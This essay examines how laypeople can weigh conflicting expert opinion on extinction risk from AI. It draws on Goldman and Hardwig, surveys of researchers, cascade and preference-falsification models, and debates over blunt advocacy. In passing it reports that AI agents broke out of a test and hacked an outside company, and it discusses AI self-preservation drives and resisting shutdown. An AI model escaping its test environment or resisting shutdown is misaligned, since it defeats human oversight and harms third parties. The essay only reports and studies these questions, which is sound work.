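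A journalist could therefore truthfully report that experts put the risk at 5 per cent or at 25 per cent, depending on which experts she asked. The summit's guests may give high figures because they have studied the danger longest, or they may have studied it because they were already alarmed.

### Which skills the question needs

Someone who predicts that AI will kill everyone is predicting that AI will become far more capable than people, that it will pursue something its makers did not intend, that nobody will stop it, and that nobody will survive. People who build AI systems know most about the first and something about the second. Whether anyone stops a dangerous system depends partly on companies and governments, which neural network engineers may know very little about. Whether a disaster would leave survivors is a question for biologists and people who study catastrophes. Professional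 forecasters may know none of these subjects well, but they have practice turning scattered evidence into probabilities.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts trusted AI researchers more on technical questions about AI than on social ones. In an earlier survey she had asked machine-learning researchers which misunderstandings lay behind people's concerns about AI, and Grace (2017) sorted the 74 written answers. Some were about unemployment or machines ruling over us, which she regarded as social questions that social scientists had not settled, so she was not too worried about disagreeing with AI researchers on them. Other researchers wrote that AI could do little beyond a few impressive examples and that nobody knew how to make it general. She thought it would be "truly shocking" if she were right on that subject and the researchers wrong, and she concluded that general AI was probably further away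 than she had supposed.

No group has any experience of human extinction, and AI safety researchers also lack the statistics that engineers in other dangerous fields rely on. Aircraft designers, for example, aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie (2026) explains in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that such a target makes little sense for alignment, the work of keeping AI systems' aims and behaviour acceptable to people, because nobody has the failure records needed to calculate it.

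### How a layperson can choose between experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considered a layperson who hears two supposed experts contradict each other. He compared her to a juror who did not see the crime but can check whether each of two eyewitnesses was really there and has good eyesight. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that the layperson can similarly use to judge the experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. The status argument relies almost entirely on agreement and credentials.

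An expert's arguments are hard for a layperson to use, because they mostly rest on claims that only another expert could check. But Goldman thought a layperson could learn something from watching a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell did well on this test in their 2016 exchange with Oren Etzioni, because he never answered their objection that his survey had not asked about danger. Worried researchers do less well when critics ask exactly how AI would kill everyone, since they often reply that some other method might work. Forecasters seldom debate in public, though some publish their reasons. Goldman also warned that a quick, smooth reply may only show that someone is a practised debater, so a layperson who watches a single debate about AI could easily pick the wrong side.

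### Agreement inside a community

Goldman argued that a layperson should not automatically side with the larger group of experts, even though agreement seems easier to judge, since anyone can count the experts on each side. If a guru's followers would repeat whatever he said, their agreement adds nothing to his word. A second expert's agreement is extra evidence only if she would be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman wrote that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, he would not tell a layperson to believe the creationists.

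AI safety specialists agree with one another more than machine-learning researchers do. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the distant future have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Its members recruit and persuade people through web forums and careers advice, make forecasts, write research papers and run prize competitions. In 2022 a fund set up by Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, paid for many of their projects. The fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community carried on. Its members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, which Ahmed and her colleagues think guarantees them a continuing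 say in debates about AI.

Ahmed and colleagues open with an imaginary computer science student who wants to know about the ethics of the technology he is learning to build. He joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds related forums, and decides to make a career of reducing the risks from AI. He takes a job building language models at a technology company, and in his spare time he reads papers on those forums about making such models safer. If he later tells a survey that AI might cause extinction, should a layperson count his answer as independent of Bostrom's?

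On Goldman's account, a researcher's agreement with Bostrom's argument is some evidence for it if he looked hard for mistakes and would have left the field had he found a serious one, but very little if he would have agreed anyway. An outsider can't easily tell which is true of him, and the students who did find a serious mistake are probably working on something else by now.

The same doubt applies to machine-learning researchers who are not worried. They too learn from supervisors, attend the same conferences and depend on one another for jobs. David Krueger's colleagues in Montreal had mostly dismissed the risk of extinction without thinking about it. Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe only the safety community, so their study can't show that its members copy each other more than other researchers do. The way a belief spreads also doesn't determine whether it is true.

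### "Wrong experts"

Machine-learning researchers have far better credentials than most people who write about extinction, but Roman Yampolskiy argues that these are the wrong credentials and lists such researchers under the heading "Wrong Experts". Most of them, he says, specialise in one branch of the field, such as computer vision, and have no special knowledge of safety. He compares them to an expert on cement, who could not be expected to know where a building's emergency exits should go.

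He is right that knowing how to build something is different from knowing how it might fail. But people who plan emergency exits have proved their expertise by timing evacuations and studying past fires. AI safety researchers can run experiments on today's systems, but nobody can yet test their claims about superintelligence this way. The field could also be more thorough about checking the claims it can test. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main claim. The sample was tiny and Navaie judged all the papers himself, but he calculates that the true share of papers citing such a check is unlikely to be above 28 per cent. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations in some detail.

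Formal credentials in AI safety are hard to interpret, partly because the field is so new. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociological study presented in 2026, found that individual researchers with "hybrid credentials" link universities to companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside academia, and may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its faults. A layperson can therefore learn less from these researchers' doctorates or peer-reviewed papers than from a chemist's. Credentials can mislead in older professions too. Goldman cites a "devastating critique" of mental health professionals, who had plenty of certificates but whose expertise was in doubt.

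Yampolskiy's rule is also weak because it treats AI safety researchers as the experts, and people mostly enter that field because they think the risk matters. The broad consensus he reports among them was therefore almost certain in advance. A critic who refuses to call any worried researcher "serious" makes the same mistake in reverse. If we dismissed machine-learning researchers as the wrong experts and safety researchers as self-selected, hardly anyone who knows much about AI would be left to ask.

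### Does knowing the literature make people worry?

People's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, known in slang as P(doom), range from Yampolskiy's 99 per cent to Yann LeCun's near zero. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) tried to find out why they differ. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies. Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also emailed about 100 doctoral students, some of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the study.

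About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and fewer than a tenth were safety researchers. Every average Field reports for the safety researchers' opinions is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered the opinion questions.

Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field found that their answers formed two clusters. In the cluster he calls "AI as a controllable tool", people who agreed that future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to agree that we could always turn them off and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. They also wanted artificial general intelligence sooner. In the cluster he calls "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people who agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control also tended to agree that technical researchers should be concerned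 about catastrophe.

These are clusters of statements, and they do not show that researchers divide neatly into two camps. The average answers to several statements were close to the middle of the scale. 77 per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstated them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Holding both views is reasonable, and someone could quote those respondents in support of either side.

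Field also asked how well people knew some AI safety terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of intelligent systems with different goals to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Most arguments that AI would resist shutdown rely on this idea, yet 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Another was "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15 per cent thought we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

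People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for only about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not having read the research than from disagreeing with it. If he is right, the opinions of sceptical machine-learning researchers should count for less, because many of them are rejecting arguments they have never encountered. But worry could also be what leads people to read the research. Researchers who are already worried have more reason to read about instrumental convergence than those who think the subject silly. The safety researchers in the sample know the vocabulary because of their jobs, and many probably chose those jobs because they were worried. A few such people could produce much of a weak correlation between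 familiarity and worry, so a simple first check would be to recalculate it without them.

Knowing the vocabulary is also an imperfect test of understanding. In the same survey, 51 per cent of respondents expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation, so many must have accepted the idea behind instrumental convergence without knowing safety researchers' term for it.

In an experiment, Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts, including an essay by Russell on the danger and a magazine article that mentioned neither general AI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but by too little to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that knowledge produces concern, because each text took under five minutes to read and only 87 people, about 22 per text, reached the last part of the survey.

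A better experiment would recruit several hundred machine-learning researchers who don't know the safety literature, and pay them so that the uninterested took part too. The organisers would randomly assign them to a serious course on that literature, an equally long course on the best arguments against it, or a course on something unrelated. They would measure everyone's understanding and concern before the course, straight after it and a year later. If concern lasted only among people who took the safety course, it might come from persuasive teaching, which works for bad ideas as well as good ones. If it also rose among people who had studied the objections, the case that knowledge produces concern would be much stronger. A cheaper study could question the same researchers every year to see whether they usually read the literature before or after they start to worry.

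Even then, a layperson should be careful in interpreting the result. People who know what a "trine" is are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology, but nobody takes this as support for astrology.

### Interests on every side

Goldman recommends trusting the less biased of two otherwise equally credible experts. He cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Yampolskiy compares the AI industry to tobacco companies, which for years assured the public that cigarettes were safe. He adds that some people, including AI researchers, may reject the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their sense of self-worth.

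Safety specialists have interests too, since many rely on the worried donors Thomas Dietterich mentioned. But on average, the guests at the 2026 summit leaned very slightly towards giving fewer resources to the danger of AI itself taking over, and strongly towards giving more to the danger of people using AI to seize power. Professional forecasters have less at stake in the answer, but also less reason to be careful with long-range predictions, because nobody will score their predictions for 2100 while they are still working.

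Goldman's advice works best when only one expert has a motive to mislead. On this question, all three groups have some reason to be wrong, and it is hard to say which group's reason is strongest.

### Track records

Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge today may be one that anyone can check later. His example was a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could not work out whether it would happen, but people in Santa Fe that day will be able to see for themselves. This method is hard to apply to extinction forecasts, because nobody will be left to confirm a correct one, and people at any earlier date can know only that extinction hasn't happened yet. A layperson therefore has to look at how well each group has done on related questions.

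Machine-learning researchers have an excellent record of building AI but a less impressive record of predicting its progress. Field cites an earlier AI Impacts survey in which the median researcher expected AI to exceed human performance in 2061. By the 2024 survey, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence had moved forward to 2042. Neither date has arrived, so neither forecast has been proved wrong, but the shift suggests that the researchers Grace deferred to in 2017 probably underestimated how fast AI would progress, even though it was the subject they knew best.

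Safety specialists have a mixed record of prediction. They warned for years that AI agents might do harm while pursuing a goal they had been given, and OpenAI's agents did so when they broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. But many have also had to move their forecasts of general AI later. The median guest at the 2026 summit expected that by 2033 AI would be able to do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

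"Superforecasters" are people whose main credential is a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting competitions, mostly on political and economic questions with answers due within a year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* compared them with AI experts and the general public in May and June 2026. Participants estimated how likely it was that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70 per cent, the median expert 62 and the median member of the public 35. On harms of this size, at least, superforecasters were slightly more worried than AI experts.

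The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how likely it was that, by 2100, AI would cause the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance at 2 per cent if AI had become only a capable assistant by 2030, and at 10 per cent if by then it could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Extinction would be one such catastrophe, so a consistent forecaster can't consider it more likely. Some of the forecasters expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before so many people died.

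These answers suggest that experts disagree about catastrophe partly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve, which a layperson will be able to check in a few years. But at the 2026 summit, guests who expected general AI sooner gave only slightly higher estimates of the risk, with a correlation of −0.25 between expected arrival date and estimated risk. People who agree about when AI will arrive can still disagree a great deal about whether anyone will be able to control it.

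## Why might researchers keep their views to themselves, and what changes that?

A count of the experts on each side of a question reflects only the views they are willing to state. Some may hide a worry, and others may repeat a dismissal they have never examined, because their colleagues seem so sure of it. A layperson could therefore choose her experts well, count them correctly and still get a false picture of what researchers in the field know.

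### Hiding an opinion and copying one

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75 per cent of the time. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, attributes this to pluralistic ignorance, in which many members of a group privately doubt a view but wrongly believe that the others accept it. Each student tried to look calm while checking the others' reactions, and saw only people who looked calm.

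The economist Timur Kuran studied people who lie about their views, which nobody in the smoky room had to do. He used the term "preference falsification" for misstating what one wants or thinks because of social pressure, and argued that it explained why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. People who hated their governments had hidden it from each other as well as from the police, so nobody could tell how many would protest once it looked safe.

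Kuran used an example much like this one to show how suddenly such a silence can end. Suppose all ten researchers in a department privately fear AI. One will say so whatever the others do. Two would speak if two colleagues already had. Six more would speak after three, four, five, six, seven and eight colleagues respectively, and the last never will. At first only one person speaks, because nobody is willing to be second. Then one of the two who were waiting for two colleagues becomes slightly braver and decides that one is enough. That makes two speakers, which brings in the other, and so on until nine of the ten have spoken. An outsider would think the department had changed its mind in a week, although only one person's willingness to speak had changed and everyone's private views had stayed the same.

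In an information cascade, people say what they believe, but they believe it because of what others did. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in 1992 how sensible people can end up in one. Suppose researchers decide one at a time whether a danger is real, starting from even odds. Each has private evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time, and can see what earlier researchers decided but not why.

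The first researcher follows her own evidence. If the second researcher's evidence agrees with her decision, he makes the same one. If it disagrees, he has one piece of evidence on each side, so he tosses a coin.

| First two decisions | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) | 0.595 |
| Both wrong | 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) | 0.195 |
| One of each | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.21 |

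If the first two agreed and the third researcher's evidence points the other way, her evidence cancels out the first researcher's. But the second researcher probably agreed because of his own evidence rather than a coin toss, so the balance still favours joining them. Two people who agree are right 75 per cent of the time (0.595 out of 0.79), and her contrary evidence lowers this only to 57 per cent, so she joins them whatever her evidence is. The fourth researcher knows this, learns nothing from her decision, and joins for the same reason. Everyone after that can do the same, however many they are, without adding any information. If the first two had disagreed, their evidence would have cancelled out and the third researcher would have relied on her own.

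A cascade eventually begins, and it leads the whole group to the right answer about 75 per cent of the time, hardly more often than one researcher alone would reach it. If just eleven of them had voted in secret, each following only their own evidence, the majority would have been right 92 per cent of the time.

A cascade is also easy to break because so little evidence supports it. If one person who joined publishes the contrary evidence she had set aside, the next person whose evidence agrees with hers has good reason to act on it, however many others have joined since.

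Real researchers argue with each other and read each other's papers, which the model leaves out. The calculation therefore shows only that a large, sincere majority may be based on the evidence of only two people, not that AI researchers were ever in a cascade.

A confidential interview could help tell these situations apart. A researcher who had been falsifying her opinion would contradict what she says in public, and one in pluralistic ignorance would misjudge what her colleagues think. A researcher who had joined a cascade would repeat her public opinion but, if asked for her reasons, would mostly point to what other people think. David Krueger used to assume that researchers must have good reasons for their calm, though he had not heard any, which sounds like a cascade.

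### Reports of private worry

Most of the evidence that AI researchers hide their fears is anecdotal. Stuart Russell has reported that senior colleagues were worried in private, and Dan Hendrycks said much the same when he launched the 2023 statement, which was meant to turn private worries into common knowledge. Both are probably telling the truth, but they are poorly placed to judge how common the worry was. People who share Russell's fears are more likely to confide in him, and some who don't may say something sympathetic to be polite. The strangers Krueger met at conferences mostly told him they were thinking about their own research, which suggests indifference more than concealment.

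People who fear extinction from AI have suggested several reasons why a researcher who starts to worry might not tell her colleagues. The subject sounds like science fiction, and she doesn't want to look like a crank. Her colleagues might take it as an attack on their field. Scientists also have little practice in holding back research because of where it might lead, so she would be proposing something few of them see as part of their job. Fear for her salary probably matters less, since many machine-learning researchers could easily find other work, and could discuss the danger much more without risking their current jobs. A former researcher at a large technology company's AI laboratory recalled that raising the subject even over lunch was a faux pas, because it distracted people, implied that their work was harmful, and made them wonder about the speaker's politics.

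AI researchers also have reason to be vague about the future of their own technology. They want their work to sound important, which means saying that AI will change the world, but they also want to sound sober and avoid claims that resemble science fiction. One way to do both is to say that the big changes will come "someday" without naming a year.

All this would explain why a worried researcher might keep quiet, but silence doesn't show that a researcher is worried. Someone who has read the arguments and found them weak has no reason to bring them up, and neither does someone who spends all day trying to get a model to work. The theory is also convenient for the people who propose it, because it lets them count silence as agreement.

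Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, treated poor discussion of AI extinction risk as a danger itself. They worried that the subject could become partisan, as climate change has, or that researchers might stop sharing ideas they thought too dangerous to publish. They cited an argument that climate scientists may understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist, but they also thought that too many unreasonable alarms could make people stop listening. They wanted someone to monitor whether AI researchers feel comfortable saying honestly, to each other and to the public, what they think AI might do.

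Yudkowsky uses a conference panel to argue that public confidence can be hollow. Most of the panel, all famous AI researchers, agreed that AGI was very far off, while two stayed quiet. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two people gave tentative answers. One said a robot would not be able to empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said no system would score 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was 50 to 60 per cent, and Yudkowsky says a new method reached about 70 per cent within months.

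He concluded that the panellists had been saying what was expected of them without consulting any model of future progress. He may be right, but experts in any field might hesitate if a stranger asked them to rule something out in front of an audience. The story is also about the timing of AI progress, and we can't infer from it whether anyone on the panel privately feared extinction.

Yudkowsky's other evidence is a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, which had the same odd gap between tasks and occupations as AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The forecast for an even chance of automation was 44 years away for tasks and 121 for occupations. Yudkowsky thinks respondents were guessing, and that their guesses followed their sense of what they ought to say. Readers of his essay pointed out a more mundane explanation. Respondents in the occupations group first answered questions about four particular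 occupations and then about one that would be automated especially late, so they may have kept pushing their answers back to stay consistent.

Many of the AI company employees who signed the 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" did so anonymously. This is better evidence of reluctance because it shows what people did and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But these signers may have been more afraid of managers or online abuse than of looking foolish to other researchers.

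### What researchers think their colleagues think

The best way to detect pluralistic ignorance is to ask people for their own opinion and then ask them to guess everyone else's. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) did this in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of 32 statements and guessed what share of the field would agree, choosing one of five bands from 0–20 per cent to 80–100 per cent.

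In a longer version of the paper, published in 2022, Michael and colleagues explained why wrong guesses matter. A young researcher might avoid a topic she thinks is important because she expects reviewers to reject it, even though many of them agree with her. The doctoral student whose supervisor warned her off the "robot apocalypse" would be in this position if the hiring committees he had in mind were privately sympathetic.

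Of the 480 people who completed the survey, the team analysed answers from the 327 who had co-written at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. These 327 were about 5 per cent of everyone who met that criterion.

| Statement | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
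| Understanding AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for the field | 56% | 58% |
| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field | 47% | 17% |
| The field should make more use of insights from neighbouring sciences | 53% | 82% |

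Respondents badly misjudged their colleagues' views on scaling and on other sciences, so the method can evidently detect such mistakes. It found almost none about catastrophe. Just over a third of the respondents thought a disaster on the scale of nuclear war was plausible, and on average they guessed that just over a third would. This is stronger evidence than the stories of private worry, and it counts against the idea that NLP researchers were badly mistaken about how many of their colleagues were concerned.

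But an accurate average can hide many wrong guesses. On whether governments should regulate NLP systems, the average guess was 35 per cent and actual agreement was 41 per cent, but Michael and colleagues found that 31 per cent of respondents had expected fewer than one in five to agree. Across the survey, guesses were typically wrong by about 20 percentage points. Respondents who said they were "completely confident" in their guesses made the largest errors, by a small margin.

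People who have no idea what others think also tend to guess near 50 per cent. That would have raised the guess about catastrophe, so respondents may really have thought that somewhat fewer than 37 per cent of their colleagues agreed. It could also explain part of the 16-point gap on the Industrial Revolution, which otherwise suggests that researchers underestimated how seriously their colleagues took AI.

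The question was about catastrophe, not extinction, and people understood it in different ways. According to *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a summary by one of the survey's authors, some respondents imagined a system failing in an unfamiliar situation and launching weapons. A reader of the summary noted that "plausible" might mean a chance of at least 1 per cent to one person and "not impossible" to another. Some respondents objected that AI systems do not make decisions. Others said they would have agreed if the question had described something less extreme than nuclear war.

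The sample was also lopsided. Michael and colleagues found that 37 per cent of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter, and that 58 per cent lived in the United States, compared with 35 per cent of the members of the field's main association. Researchers who follow arguments about AI on social media probably know better than others how divided their colleagues are.

The team did not design the survey to find preference falsification or cascades. They did not compare people's answers with what they said in public or ask where their opinions came from, and they suspected that some people answered partly to show which camp they belonged to. Researchers could also guess correctly that a third of their field is worried and still find it embarrassing to say so at a conference. Each may have guessed right without knowing that the others had too. Publishing the numbers changes that, as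 the team noted about AGI. Researchers already knew that the subject divided them, and the published results let them know that their colleagues knew it too.

### Pressure to sound worried

In an organisation that exists to prevent AI catastrophe, it is awkward to believe that the danger is small. An employee who came to put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might worry that she would lose her job and that her friends, many of whom probably work in the same field, would think she had lost her nerve or sold out. She could stay quiet for the same reasons that a professor worried about AI might.

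The evidence for this is no better than the evidence about professors. A forecaster from the community admitted feeling uneasy about social pressure to accept an argument by Nate Soares of MIRI that a well-known method of estimating the risk was biased. In an online discussion of Soares (2025), *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares wrote that hardly anyone who had studied the issues thought the chance of danger was "really small". A reader replied with the example of a researcher who had put it at around 1 per cent and had since left the forum. Nobody said why he left. But if doubters tend to leave, those who stay will overestimate how many informed people agree with them.

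The pressure can also lower the estimates people give. Soares complained in the same discussion that people who privately lean towards a 90 per cent chance of disaster will hedge when asked, because they don't want to seem overconfident to colleagues who say 25 per cent.

Michael and colleagues' method would work well for AI safety organisations. Someone could ask staff, in confidence, to estimate the risk and to guess their colleagues' average estimate. The figures from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security can't replace such a survey, because they came from guests who had agreed to make their answers public, and a guest with an embarrassingly low estimate had a reason to refuse.

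### Waiting for an alarm

People who ignore smoke will usually leave when a fire alarm rings. Yudkowsky argues that they leave because the alarm makes the danger common knowledge, so nobody looks foolish by walking out. The strength of the evidence can't explain it, since he considers smoke coming from under a door a much stronger sign of fire than an alarm, and he could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire.

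He argued that AGI would have no such alarm, because people can explain away any single advance. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers mostly learned that a machine can play chess without much general intelligence. They could say the same about Go in 2016, though he thought that result was more worrying. He predicted that people would never be able to talk about AGI being imminent "before the end" without fear of looking stupid.

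That prediction now looks too pessimistic. In 2026 Meta's chief AI officer wrote that superintelligence was arriving, and a British minister said on the radio that he was incredibly worried about extinction. People still make fun of them, but fear of ridicule no longer stops everyone from speaking. Yudkowsky was right that no single event would settle the matter, but a series of smaller ones, including the release of ChatGPT, the 2023 statement and a few resignations, each made it a little easier for the next person to speak.

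One reader of the essay argued that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, and suggested that AI researchers could prepare by deciding beforehand which development would make them act. Another proposed surveying researchers on what would alarm them, or what they were sure would not happen within a certain number of years, and checking the answers later. Writing down an answer would not make researchers braver, but they would find it harder to explain away the development they had named when it happened.

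### Blunt or careful speech

Soares wants worried people to say what they actually believe, "loudly and often", even if they work in politics. He thinks listeners will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if she presents the threat as serious and obvious. He asks for courage, by which he means naming the real problem, and says people can do this while politely telling a senator that he need not agree.

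Soares's evidence starts with a dinner where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest thing they said was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", perhaps starting in as little as three years. The story shows that a politician can be more worried about AI than the people who are trying not to alarm him. One dinner can't show how many politicians are this worried, and as some people told Soares, politicians may say what they think their supporters want to hear.

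Nate Soares gathered some informal evidence when he and Eliezer Yudkowsky asked people to endorse their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes its case bluntly, before it came out. Of about seven national security professionals, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said there was no time. Most of the people they reached through a distant personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, reacted strongly, and most endorsed it. Few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment.

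Soares deserves credit for reporting the refusals, which weaken his case. A blunt book did not get most people working in AI to talk, and they are the group whose silence needs explaining. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but when he wrote, none of them would do so in public. This is preference falsification in Kuran's sense, or something close to it, and bluntness had not yet ended it. No one sent a more cautious book to a similar group, so we can't tell whether it would have done better or worse.

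Soares and a friend also disagree about SB 1047, a California bill that would roughly have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be more explicit about extinction and to propose stronger rules. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. The friend, who had helped write it, concluded that it was slightly too controversial and might have survived if it had been milder. Soares concluded that it was too mild to make sense. He had noticed national politicians attacking AI regulation as a gift to China or to the biggest companies, as if AI were an ordinary industry, and he thought this was a natural response to a bill that was supposedly about preventing everyone's death but required only reports. He admits that the episode fits both explanations. The friend later said that the book's endorsements had slightly upset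 their picture of the Overton window, but added that what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

Some people who replied to Soares share his fears but doubt his advice. One warned against treating a claim as obvious when the listener doesn't find it so. The listener may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or takes him for an idiot, and will find it harder to ask why anyone would believe the claim. The commenter learned this when a blog post criticised him for presenting strange beliefs as obvious in a talk he had meant to invite disagreement. Soares answered that he did not want anyone to pretend, but he did want people to stop letting disputes over whether the risk is 25 or 90 per cent distract them from their agreement that the situation is terrible.

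Another reply was that researchers can speak plainly without making Soares's claim. Someone who does not believe that everyone will die can say, just as confidently, that the threat is real and that society should be doing more about it. This seems right, and it removes much of the conflict between courage and accuracy. A researcher who puts the risk at 5 per cent is as brave as Soares if she says so to people who will think the figure absurd.

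Other critics worry about ridicule and lost allies. A blunt campaign gets attention, but much of that attention may be mockery, and the campaign may make enemies of powerful people who would otherwise have ignored the subject. One critic thought it especially unwise to denounce the people who build AI, because the public looks to them to judge whether the danger is serious or science fiction. If denunciation makes worried engineers less willing to speak, the campaign loses its most persuasive witnesses. The same critic acknowledged that a cautious warning can fail because nobody notices it, and thought that being ignored was the bigger risk for now.

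The critics offer even less evidence than Soares does, mostly single experiences and guesses about how people will react. Both sides can cite events in their favor. People in the White House briefing room laughed when a reporter read out Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die, but the warning had at least been heard there. Elon Musk's remark in 2014 that AI researchers were "summoning the demon" drew far more attention than Stephen Hawking's careful article the same year, but it also contributed to the press coverage that annoyed Krueger's colleagues. Bluntness may well work better on politicians and reporters than on researchers, who have more reason to resent it. An advocate could test this fairly cheaply by sending a blunt letter to a random half of a list of legislators and researchers and a hedged letter to the other half, then counting who agreed to a meeting.

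The wave of warnings that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is the most dramatic recent case of blunt speech spreading, but it is hard to interpret. The people who spoke after him may have been worried for years and found it easier to say so once he had. In that case, the public learned something about what insiders had long thought. Or they may have become worried because he and others seemed so certain. In that case, they were joining a cascade, and the public learned no more from the later warnings than from the first few.

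## Is a view's low standing evidence that it is false?

Expert opinion is a poorer guide to the danger from AI when researchers hide their worries or are calm only because their colleagues are. But a layperson who ignored experts altogether would be wrong more often on most subjects, and perhaps on this one. The status argument therefore has some merit, though the people who use it usually don't defend it well enough.

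### The case for deferring

Much of that defence comes from the philosopher Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He starts with things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his stalling car needs its carburettor rebuilt. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, and some of it he couldn't follow even if he had it. He had struggled with first-year calculus and doubted that any amount of effort would let him check the theory of relativity.

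Hardwig thinks it would be absurd to call beliefs held on the authority of experts irrational, because then people would become less rational as their society learned more. He argues that a layperson can have good reason to believe a claim if she has good reason to think that someone else has good reason to believe it. If she insists on working everything out for herself, she will end up with cruder beliefs. She may raise objections, but she has to let the expert judge them, even if they still seem good to her afterwards. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. He describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

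On this view, someone who has never trained a neural network should hesitate to overrule people who do it for a living, however convincing she finds a warning about extinction. Experience seems to support this, since most startling claims that specialists reject are wrong. Hardwig mentions laetrile, a supposed cancer cure that does not work. A patient who blamed her doctors' scorn for it on closed minds would have made a terrible mistake.

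But Hardwig defines an expert as someone who has carried out a sustained inquiry into the question, and he trusts experts more than laypeople only where such an inquiry can help to answer it. A prize for work on neural networks does not show that the winner has inquired into whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. Some researchers have done so and rejected the danger. Most of the experts David Krueger met in Montreal, however, had not thought about it, so a layperson who deferred to them would have been relying on their first impressions.

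Hardwig also concedes that when experts disagree, a layperson has no method for choosing between them and should suspend belief if she can. Experts on AI do disagree, so his argument gives her no reason to conclude that the danger is unreal. But suspending belief doesn't help her much if she has to decide whether to support a law. She would do better to let each expert's opinion change her estimate of the danger, but by less the more likely he was to hold that opinion whether or not it was true.

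### How much a dismissal should count

Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 startling claims are true. A layperson who hasn't yet heard from any expert should give each claim a 20 per cent chance of being true. Leading figures then dismiss 720 of the 800 false claims and 120 of the 200 true ones. Of the 840 dismissed claims, 120 are true, or about 14 per cent, so learning that leading figures dismiss a claim should lower the layperson's estimate from 20 to about 14 per cent.

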